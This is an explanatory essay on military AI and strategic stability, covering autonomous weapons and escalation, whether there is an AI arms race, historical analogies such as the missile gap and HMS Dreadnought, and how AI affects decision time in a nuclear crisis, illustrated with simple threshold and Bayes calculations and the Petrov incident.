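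Suppose a patrol boat fires a shot well wide of a foreign ship. The ship's captain would probably recognise the shot as a warning and might turn away. Some defences already aim automatically at the source of incoming fire, as Altmann and Sauer note, and a simple rule like that doesn't distinguish a deliberate miss from an attack. Machines can also make restraint harder to signal. If a drone turns back, the opponent can't easily tell whether its government ordered it back or its battery was low. A wargame at the American research institute RAND raised the same concern.

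Autonomous weapons could, in theory, help deter an adversary. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* retells a scenario in which Horowitz imagined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with American ships that would fire automatically on any Soviet ship breaking the blockade. Moscow would then have had to choose between war and peace, which might have deterred the Soviets. But Washington would have had to convince them that the ships really were autonomous, and they could have thought it was bluffing.

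Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that a drone has no life to lose, so its owner can program it to hold fire where a frightened sailor would shoot. Rodriguez also suggested to Scharre that today's language models contain a good deal of information about the stakes and can be trained to be cautious.

Both points are reasonable, but they involve giving up some speed. An owner who makes a swarm wait gives up part of the advantage of having one. And software that must act in a fraction of a second is likely to be much simpler than a model that can reason about what an opponent intends.

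### Deciding before the crisis

Leaders who expect to have no time to decide later may delegate the decision in advance. Horowitz, who wrote about this in a 2019 article, "When Speed Kills", thinks AI in conventional forces could create this pressure. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his remark that fighting at machine speed lets a country win sooner but also lose sooner. A government might fear that it would be defeated, or its leaders killed, before it had properly considered using nuclear weapons. Launch on warning and pre-delegation would then look more attractive, even if its nuclear forces used no AI.

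The Soviet Union designed Perimeter for a situation like this. Schwartz and Horowitz write that once someone switched the system on, its sensors monitored radiation, seismic shocks and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and found no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker. Horowitz adds that, by most accounts, rockets would then have carried the launch order to commanders elsewhere.

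Perimeter does not fit the critics' argument well. It required an explosion, so a false radar warning alone should not have set it off. A Soviet leader who trusted it also had less reason to launch at the first warning, because retaliation would follow even if Moscow were destroyed. A person still had to take the final step. The risk was that an accidental explosion might coincide with a communications failure, leaving an isolated officer with the power to start a nuclear war and very little information.

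American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances. In 2019 two writers on nuclear strategy, Lowther and McGiffin, argued that the United States might need an automated response system of its own. They reasoned that hypersonic and stealthy missiles leave so little time that a first strike could cripple the command system before anyone ordered retaliation.

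Some leaders might automate their weapons to make a threat more believable. To test this, Schwartz and Horowitz gave British members of parliament and two samples of the British public a story about a future Russian invasion of Estonia. Each person read one of several Russian threats, chosen at random, warning NATO countries not to help Estonia. People found an explicit nuclear threat more credible than a vague one, and were readier to give in to it. An automated threat was somewhat more effective than an explicit threat that humans would carry out, though the evidence for this was less consistent. The public thought automation made an accident more likely, but the members of parliament did not.

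Survey answers are a weak guide to what a cabinet would do in a real crisis, but they are a reason to take the danger seriously because they suggest that a reckless government could gain something by giving up control.

Horowitz thinks most governments would refuse. Leaders dislike limiting their own choices, and armed forces want full control over weapons that can cause mass destruction. Governments have also long planned for conventional defeat, so they would have a nuclear plan even if defeat came quickly. The United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

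This is a good answer to the fear of a fully automatic launch, but a weaker one to pre-delegation, which keeps a human in control, though a more junior one. As Horowitz acknowledges, plans for a conventional defeat help less if conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because an attack on one could disable the other.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed an older form of the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling (1980) starts with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may shoot for fear that the other will, and each knows that the other is afraid.

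A simple calculation shows how speed can make this fear more dangerous. Let *a* be the cost to a state of striking first, and *b* the cost if the enemy strikes first. Let *p* be the chance, in its leaders' view, that the enemy is about to attack. If waiting costs nothing when no attack comes, then:

cost of striking first = *a*

expected cost of waiting = *p* × *b*

striking first looks better when *p* > *a*/*b*

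Suppose *a* is 60 and *b* is 100 (both figures are invented). The threshold is then 60/100, so leaders would strike only if they thought the chance of an enemy attack was above 60 per cent. Schelling's more general rule compares the odds of an attack with the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from wrongly holding back. Here those losses are 60 and 40, and odds of 60 to 40 equal a 60 per cent chance.

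Now suppose that faster weapons make an enemy's first strike much worse, because the victim has no time to get aircraft off the ground or send out orders. If *b* rises to 240, the threshold falls to 60/240, or 25 per cent. Leaders who put the chance of attack at 30 per cent would have waited before, since waiting had an expected loss of 30 and striking a loss of 60. With the faster weapons, the same 30 per cent estimate gives waiting an expected loss of 72, so striking looks better.

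Schelling found that, between calm and well-informed players, fear of attack would not keep feeding on itself until somebody shot. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and falling victim to a surprise attack −0.5. Each player knows the chance that the other will attack irrationally or by accident. If that chance is 20 per cent on both sides, both hold their fire. If it passes 50 per cent for either player, the other wants to strike first, and both attack at once. Below that threshold, fears about the other side's fears give neither player more reason to attack. Speed could still start a war between calm players by lowering the threshold to the chance of attack that they already fear.

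The spiral returns if nervousness affects the players' decisions, because one player's nervousness makes the other nervous too. It can also return among calm players who depend on imperfect warning systems. A crew determined not to miss a bomber will mistake more seagulls for bombers. As a state becomes more afraid, it demands less evidence before it responds, which makes an accidental attack more likely. Its opponent then has reason to do the same, and both end up less safe. Warning software has the same trade-off if its owner can adjust how much evidence triggers an alarm. The opponent can't easily check the setting, so it may assume the worst.

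The *a*/*b* threshold allows for only two choices, but leaders could also disperse their aircraft or telephone the other capital. It also leaves out what they might learn by waiting, since a few more minutes might show that the alarm was false. Faster systems could also do more than raise *b*. Earlier warning could lower *b*, and a quicker and more destructive first strike could lower *a*.

For nuclear powers, the most important complication is retaliation. A state that attacks a country whose missile submarines survive can still expect a nuclear attack in return, so *a* is nearly as large as *b*. If *a* is 230 and *b* is 240, the threshold is about 96 per cent. If they are equal, striking first never looks better, however much a state fears being attacked. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, called for nuclear forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory"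 when the warning lights flash. Faster weapons change the calculation much less for a state that has such forces and trusts them. The critics' case is stronger for states that lack them, and for air bases, drone swarms and other conventional forces that a first strike could destroy.

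## The case that the race is exaggerated, and how long a lead lasts

Most advocates and critics of speed accept that the great powers are racing, but sceptics doubt it. If the sceptics are right, the strategic window either doesn't exist or will still be open in a few years, and a government has time to test its software properly before using it.

### What counts as an arms race

Paul Scharre fears a flash war, but he doesn't think there is an arms race in AI. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states at once. The states must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely connected foreign and defence policies, and their rivalry, rather than domestic politics, must drive the growth. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a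 year after inflation. In an arms race it passes 10 per cent and can reach 25.

The United States and China arguably meet the conditions about capabilities and policies, so Scharre's objection was about spending. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion for AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or 0.7 per cent of the total. In October 2025, Scharre told Rodriguez that the share was about 1 per cent. Senior officials call AI their top priority, but he thought their budget showed that the real priority was the F-35 fighter.

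Wallace's test is about growth, so a small share doesn't quite settle the matter. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* uses a narrower count, in which the Pentagon's AI request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or 31 per cent a year. But the extra billion was little more than 0.1 per cent of American defence spending, so AI spending could grow at that rate for years without much effect on the total.

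The total may be about to jump for other reasons. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, gives American defence appropriations of roughly $1 trillion for 2026 and a request of $1.5 trillion for 2027. If Congress agreed, spending would grow by half in one year. The $54 billion that the Pentagon wants for its autonomous warfare group is more than ten times Bloomberg's AI figure for 2020, though much of it would buy drones.

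China's announced defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent each year from 2023 to 2025. That is faster than Wallace's norm but below his threshold, although many outside analysts think China spends more than it announces. The United States could soon be increasing its spending at an arms-race pace, but by Wallace's definition that would not be a race unless an opponent did the same. It could become one if China responds with similar increases.

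### Good models and good armies

Other sceptics accept that states are competing but think they are pursuing the wrong goal. Some people in Washington and Silicon Valley expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that matches or exceeds human thinking, and believe the first country to build it will gain a lead that nobody can close. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued against this view in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025). Researchers can't agree on what AGI is, so nobody can say what would count as building it.

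Horowitz and Kahn also think that countries gain more from using a general technology well than from inventing it. The German engineer Nikolaus Otto invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company that innovated in production. Horowitz and Kahn fear that the United States will keep making the most impressive models while other countries make better use of weaker ones. China wants widespread use of AI across its industries by 2027.

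Part of their case is already out of date, because they gave some weight to the shallow reasoning of 2025's models, and models have improved a great deal since. Their point about adoption doesn't depend on how well models reason. They still want Washington to act, but through a long-term effort rather than a rush, starting with training for officials and better computing infrastructure.

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), the political scientist Jon Lindsay explained why armies may find AI especially hard to adopt. Commercial AI works well where companies have plenty of data, many chances to train their systems and settled rules. An online shop, for example, may see millions of similar purchases a day. Wars, by contrast, are rare, the enemy hides and lies, and no court enforces the rules.

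Lindsay's main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan in the 1980s for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy. Programmers would have to guess how enemy missiles and decoys behaved, and the enemy could change that behavior on the day of an attack. Engineers usually make military software reliable by repairing it in the field. In Vietnam, they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. Parnas pointed out that in a nuclear war they would have 30 to 90 minutes to make such repairs.

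Lindsay jokes that fighting at machine speed will stay a decade off for ever. The war with Iran is some evidence against this. An American official quoted by Steckler said that image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's model Claude to the Maven system raised it to 5,000. Lindsay's prediction that armies would use AI mostly in orderly, well-organised settings has held up better. A targeting headquarters with good data is such a setting, much like an office, while people still fly most of the drones nearer the front.

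### Race talk as a self-fulfilling prophecy

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risks at Cambridge, calls the race to a decisive lead a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. An article in Transformer, which draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives an example. In the summer of 2025, during an AI conference in Shanghai, the US government published an action plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. If those people lose the argument, China will speed up, and American officials will take this as proof they were right about the race.

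The evidence that the race to AGI is a fiction comes mostly from Chinese policy. China's main plan for AI doesn't mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards it. Beijing has made no concerted attempt to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state project would require.

Some of the people who warn of an AI race also profit from it. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI, and his company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. A financial interest doesn't make such claims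 false, but they still need to be checked.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is stronger on AGI than on military AI. The Chinese army's purchase requests suggest that it is in a hurry to use existing software, which could be true even if nobody in Beijing is planning for superintelligence. Talk of a race also began partly in China. Washington became alarmed in 2017, when China announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Xi told his army to accelerate in the same year.

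The blog AI Impacts distinguishes between people who are racing and incentives that make racing the best selfish choice. If the incentives don't favour racing, governments that race are making a mistake, and either could stop without waiting for the other.

Rushed testing can cause harm even without a foreign rival. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, was behind schedule in the 1990s, and its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem that can occur during descent. In April 2000 the same problem caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre describes the case in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* and quotes the programme's manager as saying that a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. He fears a supposed race with China would put similar pressure on people who test AI.

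### The missile gap, 1957–61

The United States has raced against an imaginary Soviet lead before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, the R-7, and in October it used a version of that rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. The Soviet lead in testing was real, but Americans feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have enough missiles in service to destroy American bombers on the ground.

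In August 1958 an American intelligence estimate judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental ballistic missiles in service in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. In 1959 the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop wrote that the Soviet Union would have 1,500 by 1963, against 130 American ones. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged such figures by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In 1961 the Soviet Union had about four R-7s, its first intercontinental missile, in service.

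The analysts had based their estimates on the capacity of Soviet industry, without knowing what Moscow had decided to build. The R-7 was enormous and took many hours to prepare for launch, so the Soviets deployed very few and waited for a better missile. American U-2 spy planes found hardly any launch sites, but they had photographed only part of the country, so the US Air Force, whose estimates were the highest, could always argue that the missiles were elsewhere.

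The supposed missile gap helped the Air Force argue for more missiles and bombers of its own. Convair, which made the Atlas missile, stood to sell more of them. One of its executives, Thomas Lanphier, passed alarming figures to Senator Stuart Symington, who sought the presidency in 1960. John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans in that year's election and won. President Eisenhower had good reason to doubt that the gap existed, but he could not explain why without revealing the U-2 flights. Khrushchev also benefited for a time, because other governments overestimated his strength.

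Eisenhower sped up the American missile programmes and sent medium-range missiles to Britain, Italy and Turkey. Kennedy expanded the force much further. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 shorter-range Polaris missiles on 41 submarines. The missile gap was not the only reason for the build-up, and some of the spending was worthwhile because the submarines gave Washington a second-strike force that did not need to launch in a hurry.

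The evidence against the missile gap came from satellites. In August 1960 the Corona satellite returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 flights combined. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but the White House quickly disowned the remark. By September the official estimate of Soviet missile launchers had fallen to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. In October McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet first strike as the Soviets could do by striking first.

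By then the Soviet Union was the side behind in missiles. Many historians think this was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. The Soviet Union also greatly expanded its intercontinental missile force, and by about 1970 it had more of these missiles than the United States. This is the best historical evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, though Soviet leaders might well have built a large force anyway.

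### HMS Dreadnought

Some leads are real, which raises the question of how long they last. In December 1906 the Royal Navy put HMS *Dreadnought* into service. She carried ten 12-inch guns instead of the mixture of large and medium guns on earlier battleships, and her steam turbines drove her at 21 knots, faster than any other battleship. She made every older battleship look out of date, including those of the Royal Navy, which had far more of them than any other navy.

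Germany's first ship of this kind, SMS *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, so Britain's lead over its main rival lasted less than three years. The United States and Japan were already working on similar ships when Britain built its first.

Even so, when *Nassau* was ready Britain had seven ships of the new type, counting battlecruisers, which had similar guns but less armour and more speed. When war came in August 1914 it had 29, including one Australian ship, and Germany had 17. Britain had lost its lead in design by 1909, but it stayed ahead in numbers because its shipyards could build faster and its government was willing to pay for more ships.

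Britain also overestimated its rival in the naval race with Germany. In March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 of the new ships by the spring of 1912. The opposition gave even higher figures, and crowds demanded that Britain build eight new ships at once. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the increase, later recalled that the admirals had wanted six ships and those who wanted to save money had offered four, but the government settled on eight. In the spring of 1912 Germany had nine in service. But the extra British ships were useful when war came, so a government that overestimates a threat may still buy something it later needs.

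### The American nuclear monopoly

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the sceptics, because for a time only one side had them. The American monopoly lasted about four years, from the first US test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

American officials had disagreed about how long their nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, spoke of about 20 years, while the scientists Vannevar Bush and James Conant had predicted three or four. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Spies had helped the Soviets, whose first bomb closely followed an American design. The Soviets also knew from the American bombs that such a weapon was possible, so they could expect their own effort to succeed.

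The American nuclear monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948, and crews needed days to assemble one. The monopoly didn't stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948, though it may have discouraged him from going further.

The American lead in the number of nuclear weapons lasted much longer than the American monopoly. In 1960 the United States had more than 18,000 and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Bondar and Mande expect drone software to give its first builder the upper hand for a generation, as they say the bomb did. Their comparison is roughly right if it refers to the larger arsenal, but wrong if it refers to sole possession. As with the battleships, the longer lead came from factories and money, and the United States had to keep spending to maintain it.

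### The lead in AI models

The best American AI models are ahead of the best Chinese ones by a small margin. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, cites Stanford University's *AI Index* for a gap of 2.7 per cent on a ranking called Arena, down from 17 per cent in 2023. Arena shows people answers from two unnamed models, asks which is better and turns the votes into ratings. The best models score about 1,500, so 2.7 per cent is roughly 40 points. The usual formula for such ratings, borrowed from chess, gives

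share of votes for the leader = 1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 56 per cent

People would therefore prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons. This lead is narrow, but Arena measures what people like in a conversation, so a model could be much better at planning a military campaign or breaking into a network without gaining many votes.

Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist, thinks distillation is a major reason the gap has narrowed. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a powerful model, the "teacher", and records its answers, including any reasoning it shows. The developer then trains a weaker model, the "student", to produce the same answers. The developer doesn't need access to the teacher's inner workings, so a company cannot prevent copying just by keeping its model on its own servers.

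Elbaum's example is Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made in 2023 for about $600. They used answers from an OpenAI model to retrain a small model that Meta had already built. Elbaum estimates that Meta's model cost $82,000 to train. Comparing the two figures makes copying look cheaper than it is, because the $600 paid only for the last step. A country that wants to copy the best models still needs a good model to start from and chips to train it on.

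Competitors also cannot begin distilling a model until they have access to it. Elbaum therefore proposes that American companies give the Pentagon their most capable models some time before releasing them to the public. Lawfare, however, concludes that racing ahead often speeds up rivals, because AI knowledge leaks so easily that they can learn from discoveries an American company paid for.

Scharre doubts that a lead of this size matters to an army at all. He told Rodriguez that the best American companies might be six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese, but that the American military was at least five years behind its own country's companies, so the advantage "means nothing". That goes slightly too far, as a small sum shows:

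lead in the field = lead in models + rival's time to adopt − own time to adopt

If American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones and both armies take five years to put a new model to use, the American army starts using it nine months earlier. If the American army takes six years and the Chinese army takes five, the Chinese army is first by three months. Scharre is right that adoption matters more than the lead in models, because an army that shortens its delay by a year gains more time than the nine-month lead provides.

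### Drones in Ukraine

Leads in drone warfare have been even shorter. Both sides in Ukraine began with cheap radio-controlled drones, and both learned to jam the signal. One answer was to connect the drone to its pilot with a long fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed. Russia took an early advantage because senior Ukrainians thought the idea too crude until soldiers at the front demanded the drones. Another answer is software that keeps the drone heading for its target after the link is lost.

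A Ukrainian company sells AI-assisted guidance for $300 a drone. According to a CSIS report that Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Russian drones have used the same American-designed chips as Ukrainian ones, so Ukraine cannot expect to keep this advantage to itself.

Ukraine has adjusted its procedures to this pace. Testing and approving an uncrewed system took one or two years before 2022 and can now take as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if a drone doesn't work, "we simply stop using it". This is sensible for a cheap drone with a pilot, because little is lost when one fails, but it would be a poor way to test software that recommends targets in a city.

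The United States also copies other countries' weapons. Its LUCAS attack drone is a reverse-engineered version of Iran's Shahed. The manufacturer, which may have had as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. Scharre (2026) expects more such copying. He thinks the United States will not have the advantage in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision-guided weapons, because smaller states and armed groups can also get drones and AI.

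### Eight bottlenecks

Steckler used autonomous drones to find out what would slow the American military down. He drew on interviews and on his own service, and sorted the obstacles into eight groups:

| Bottleneck | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best software for recognising objects performs about 30 per cent worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory. |
| Culture | The Army paired Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones until 2025, though some units were leaving the drones at home. |
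| Bureaucracy | Replicator, a 2023 programme, promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years and delivered hundreds. |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk drone to pay for something newer. |
| Industry | American rules bar Chinese parts from weapons, and one manufacturer said this made drones 100 times more expensive to build. |
| Testing | The Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew a year after the contract but needed six more years to win approval. |
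| Integration | During fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain put off an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat. |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s waited up to an hour for permission to fire. |

Buying better AI would help with only a few of these obstacles. Steckler wants the Pentagon to remove some of the others, but to keep testing and oversight and modernise them. He worries that it is doing the reverse. In May 2025 it cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent. Cutting tests could slow adoption, because soldiers who don't trust a system may refuse to use it, as the ship's captain did.

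Steckler chose drones partly because they are among the hardest cases. Software on its own needs no factory or battery, and Maven's jump to 5,000 targets a day suggests software can spread through a headquarters much faster. The eight bottlenecks are therefore good evidence against a sudden transformation of the whole military, but weaker evidence against a rapid change in how it finds targets or attacks computer networks.

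### The advocates' reply

Advocates of speed can accept nearly all of this and still want to hurry, because an army that needs ten years to learn how to use a technology should start now. Steckler expects that a war with China would remove many of the obstacles, but that it might then be too late, since the United States would still need new factories, parts from outside China and different training. Even supplying existing aircraft takes time. Washington agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine in May 2023, and the first arrived in August 2024.

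This is a good argument for starting early, but it doesn't justify every kind of haste. Training operators and building factories takes years, and waiting to start doesn't make either safer. But delaying an untested targeting system for a few more months of testing could reveal faults that would kill people. In his January strategy, Hegseth opposes both kinds of delay without distinguishing between them.

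A short lead can also decide a short war. In 1866 Prussian infantry had rifles that loaded at the breech, so they could fire several times as fast as the Austrians and could reload lying down. Prussia won in seven weeks. Austria began converting its rifles to the new system the next year, when it was too late. (France had a better rifle than Prussia in 1870 and lost anyway.)

A brief lead is worth little to a state that does not plan to attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a lead lasts six months and the chance of war is 4 per cent a year. The chance that war starts during the lead is then only about 2 per cent. Being behind is more dangerous because an aggressor can choose to attack then. A defender therefore has a much stronger reason to avoid falling far behind than to sprint ahead.

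The war with Iran gives little support to the expectation that faster targeting wins short wars. American forces had a large advantage in software and struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, but Steckler finds that they struggled to get good strategic results from the bombing. Striking quickly did not determine what Iran's government would do next. But the faster side might gain more in a war with China, where both sides would be hunting each other's ships.

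Some advocates think we can't rely on history, because AGI would improve itself and leave every rival behind. One writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the winner's monopoly could be almost endless. According to a reply from the same institute, Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely, as the Soviet Union did after the United States built the atomic bomb, unless the first system proved decisive immediately. If it did, we could learn little from the battleships or the bomb. A government that expected the first system to be decisive might even consider attacking its rival first.

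### What would settle it

Advocates should expect the gaps between rival models to widen as AI does more of the work of improving AI, while sceptics should expect copying to keep the gaps narrow. The shrinking gap on Arena favours the sceptics so far, but Arena covers only publicly available models, and a laboratory might have a much better model that it has not released.

A better measure would be the time between one army's first use of a new system in combat and its opponent's first use of an equivalent. In Ukraine this often seems to take months. If the same proved true of software that plans operations or directs swarms, a government could stop fearing a permanent lead. If rivals tried and failed for five years to match such a system, advocates of adopting first would have a strong case.

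It would also help to know whether China would match American restraint. If the United States lengthened its testing and China did the same, or at least did not speed up, that would support Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that each side is racing partly in response to what the other says. If China pressed on regardless, that would support the advocates' claim that a rival will not wait. Nobody has run this test, and one trial would prove little, because Chinese leaders have their own reasons for adopting AI.

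Governments will find a gap in AI harder to disprove than a gap in missiles, because satellites like Corona could photograph launch pads but can't photograph algorithms. Scharre told Rodriguez that states can count each other's ships and aircraft, but may have no way to compare their swarming software except by fighting. Much of what limits an army's progress is easier to see, including its drone factories, training schools and large exercises. Intelligence agencies would learn more about a rival's progress by watching these than from its speeches or its models' rank on Arena.

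## Does AI leave decision-makers less time or more?

Even a modest AI system can change how long a commander has to think. An intelligence officer who used to spend six hours comparing satellite pictures of a port might now get the comparison in a minute, and could use the time saved to work out why the ships have moved. This is what Horowitz meant by buying back time. The idea appeals to people who fear faster decisions as well as to those who want them.

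In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said he expected AI to improve his command's decisions but that it must never make them. Some of the experts Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn consulted for their 2018 RAND study, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, similarly thought AI could steady a crisis by making intelligence more accurate. Others expected it to bring new kinds of mistakes.

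The political scientist Sarah Kreps goes further in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks crises escalate mostly because each side misreads the other, and that a sufficiently general AI could reduce the misreading. Before ordering a blockade, for instance, a president could ask it how the blockade would affect the other country's politics, or how likely fighting would be to spread through allies and proxies. If rival governments ran simulations with similar methods, they might come to expect roughly the same consequences from the same move.

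Kreps's argument is more about misunderstanding than about time, but the two are related, because a government that has already thought through what a blockade would do has less to work out once the crisis begins. The argument also depends on her assumption that governments can see roughly how far their rivals' AI has come. She admits that a state that becomes more open while its rival stays secretive could lose out, and that a model's errors could build up over several steps of a decision and cause an escalation nobody wanted.

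Geist doubts that AI will make war so easy to read. He argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI also helps the side that wants to hide or deceive. Eli Talbert, an American reserve officer and data scientist, describes Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert that offer some evidence for this (*The Triage Trap*, 2026). Decoy artillery drew one side's strikes away from the real guns, and the deceived side reportedly lost about half its force. If software finds fifty guns in a minute but forty are decoys, an officer still has to spend hours working out which ones are real.

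### The minutes before a missile lands

The time budget for a nuclear attack, the hardest case, shows how far faster analysis could help. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command, put the flight time of a land-based missile between Russia and the United States at about 30 minutes. Warning crews had three minutes to make a first assessment, and land-based missiles could leave their silos about five minutes after the president's order. Satellites need roughly a minute to spot a rocket's flame. If we assume that, after the first assessment, it takes another seven minutes to compare the satellite warning with radar, get the president on the line and explain the situation, the whole assessment takes ten minutes.

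| Minutes | Flight | Detect | Assess | Respond | Left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| AI halves assessment | 30 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 19 |
| Faster attack halves flight time | 15 | 1 | 10 | 5 | −1 |
| Both | 15 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

In the second row, AI gives the president five more minutes to decide, about a third more. In the third row, halving the flight time takes away 15 minutes, so the missiles would land a minute before the president could finish responding, even if the decision took no time. Software can't recover all 15 minutes, because the whole assessment takes only ten.

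The situation in the third row has been possible for decades. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that missiles from Soviet submarines off the East Coast could reach the White House in six to eight minutes. Faster analysis could not solve that problem. The United States relied instead on its own submarines, which could retaliate later, and on arrangements for others to act if the president was dead.

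The value of the five minutes in the second row also depends on how the president uses them. Early-warning radars in Greenland and Alaska can't detect a missile until it rises above their horizon, perhaps ten minutes into its flight, and software can't shorten that wait. If AI finishes the assessment six minutes after launch, the president hears about the attack before the radars could have confirmed it. The extra time helps if the president waits for the radars, but a president who decides at once would be deciding faster than before, with less evidence.

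### What a second sensor is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much that wait could matter. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given occasion is 1 in 10,000. A sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, so it detects 99 of every 100 real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 of every 100 quiet occasions. Then it raises an alarm:

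chance of attack after one alarm = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 1 per cent

The chance that an alarm is real is low because attacks are so rare. In a million occasions there would be 100 attacks. The sensor would detect 99 of them, but it would also raise 9,999 false alarms.

If a second, independent and equally accurate sensor stays silent, the chance of an attack falls back to 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 per cent. This is because silence is 99 times as likely when there is no attack as when there is one, which exactly cancels the first alarm. If the second sensor also raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 50 per cent. By waiting a few minutes for the second sensor, the president could therefore learn whether an attack is very unlikely or about as likely as not.

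If leaders in a crisis already think the chance of attack is 1 in 100, a single alarm from the same sensor raises that estimate to 50 per cent. If a second sensor then detects nothing, the estimate falls back to 1 per cent. Checking is more useful in a crisis, when people also feel least able to wait.

Better sensors would also help, and AI may provide them. If the prior chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, an alarm from a sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time means about a 1 per cent chance of attack. A real warning system with that error rate would be useless. If the sensor is right 99.99 per cent of the time, an alarm means a 50 per cent chance. But engineers would find it hard to establish that a sensor was that accurate, since they have no real nuclear attacks to test it on.

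The calculation assumes that the second sensor is independent of the first. In November 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, which had detected nothing, and the alarm was over within minutes. A second computer reading the same training data would have wrongly confirmed the attack.

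### What Petrov did with his minutes

Stanislav Petrov had much less information when the Soviet satellite system Oko raised an alarm just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, so an American attack did not seem absurd. The system reported one missile and then four more, and classed the warning as highly reliable.

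All five alarms came from one system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered a false alarm from a satellite, and the same cause could easily trigger another a minute later. By the arithmetic above, the four later alarms added far less evidence than four independent ones would have.

Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that operators of other equipment had seen no missiles, but that his instructions were to rely on the computer. He distrusted the new system, and he thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He reported a malfunction and waited. After 23 minutes nothing had landed, and he knew he had been right. He later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even, which is what the formula gives for one alarm and a prior chance of 1 in 100.

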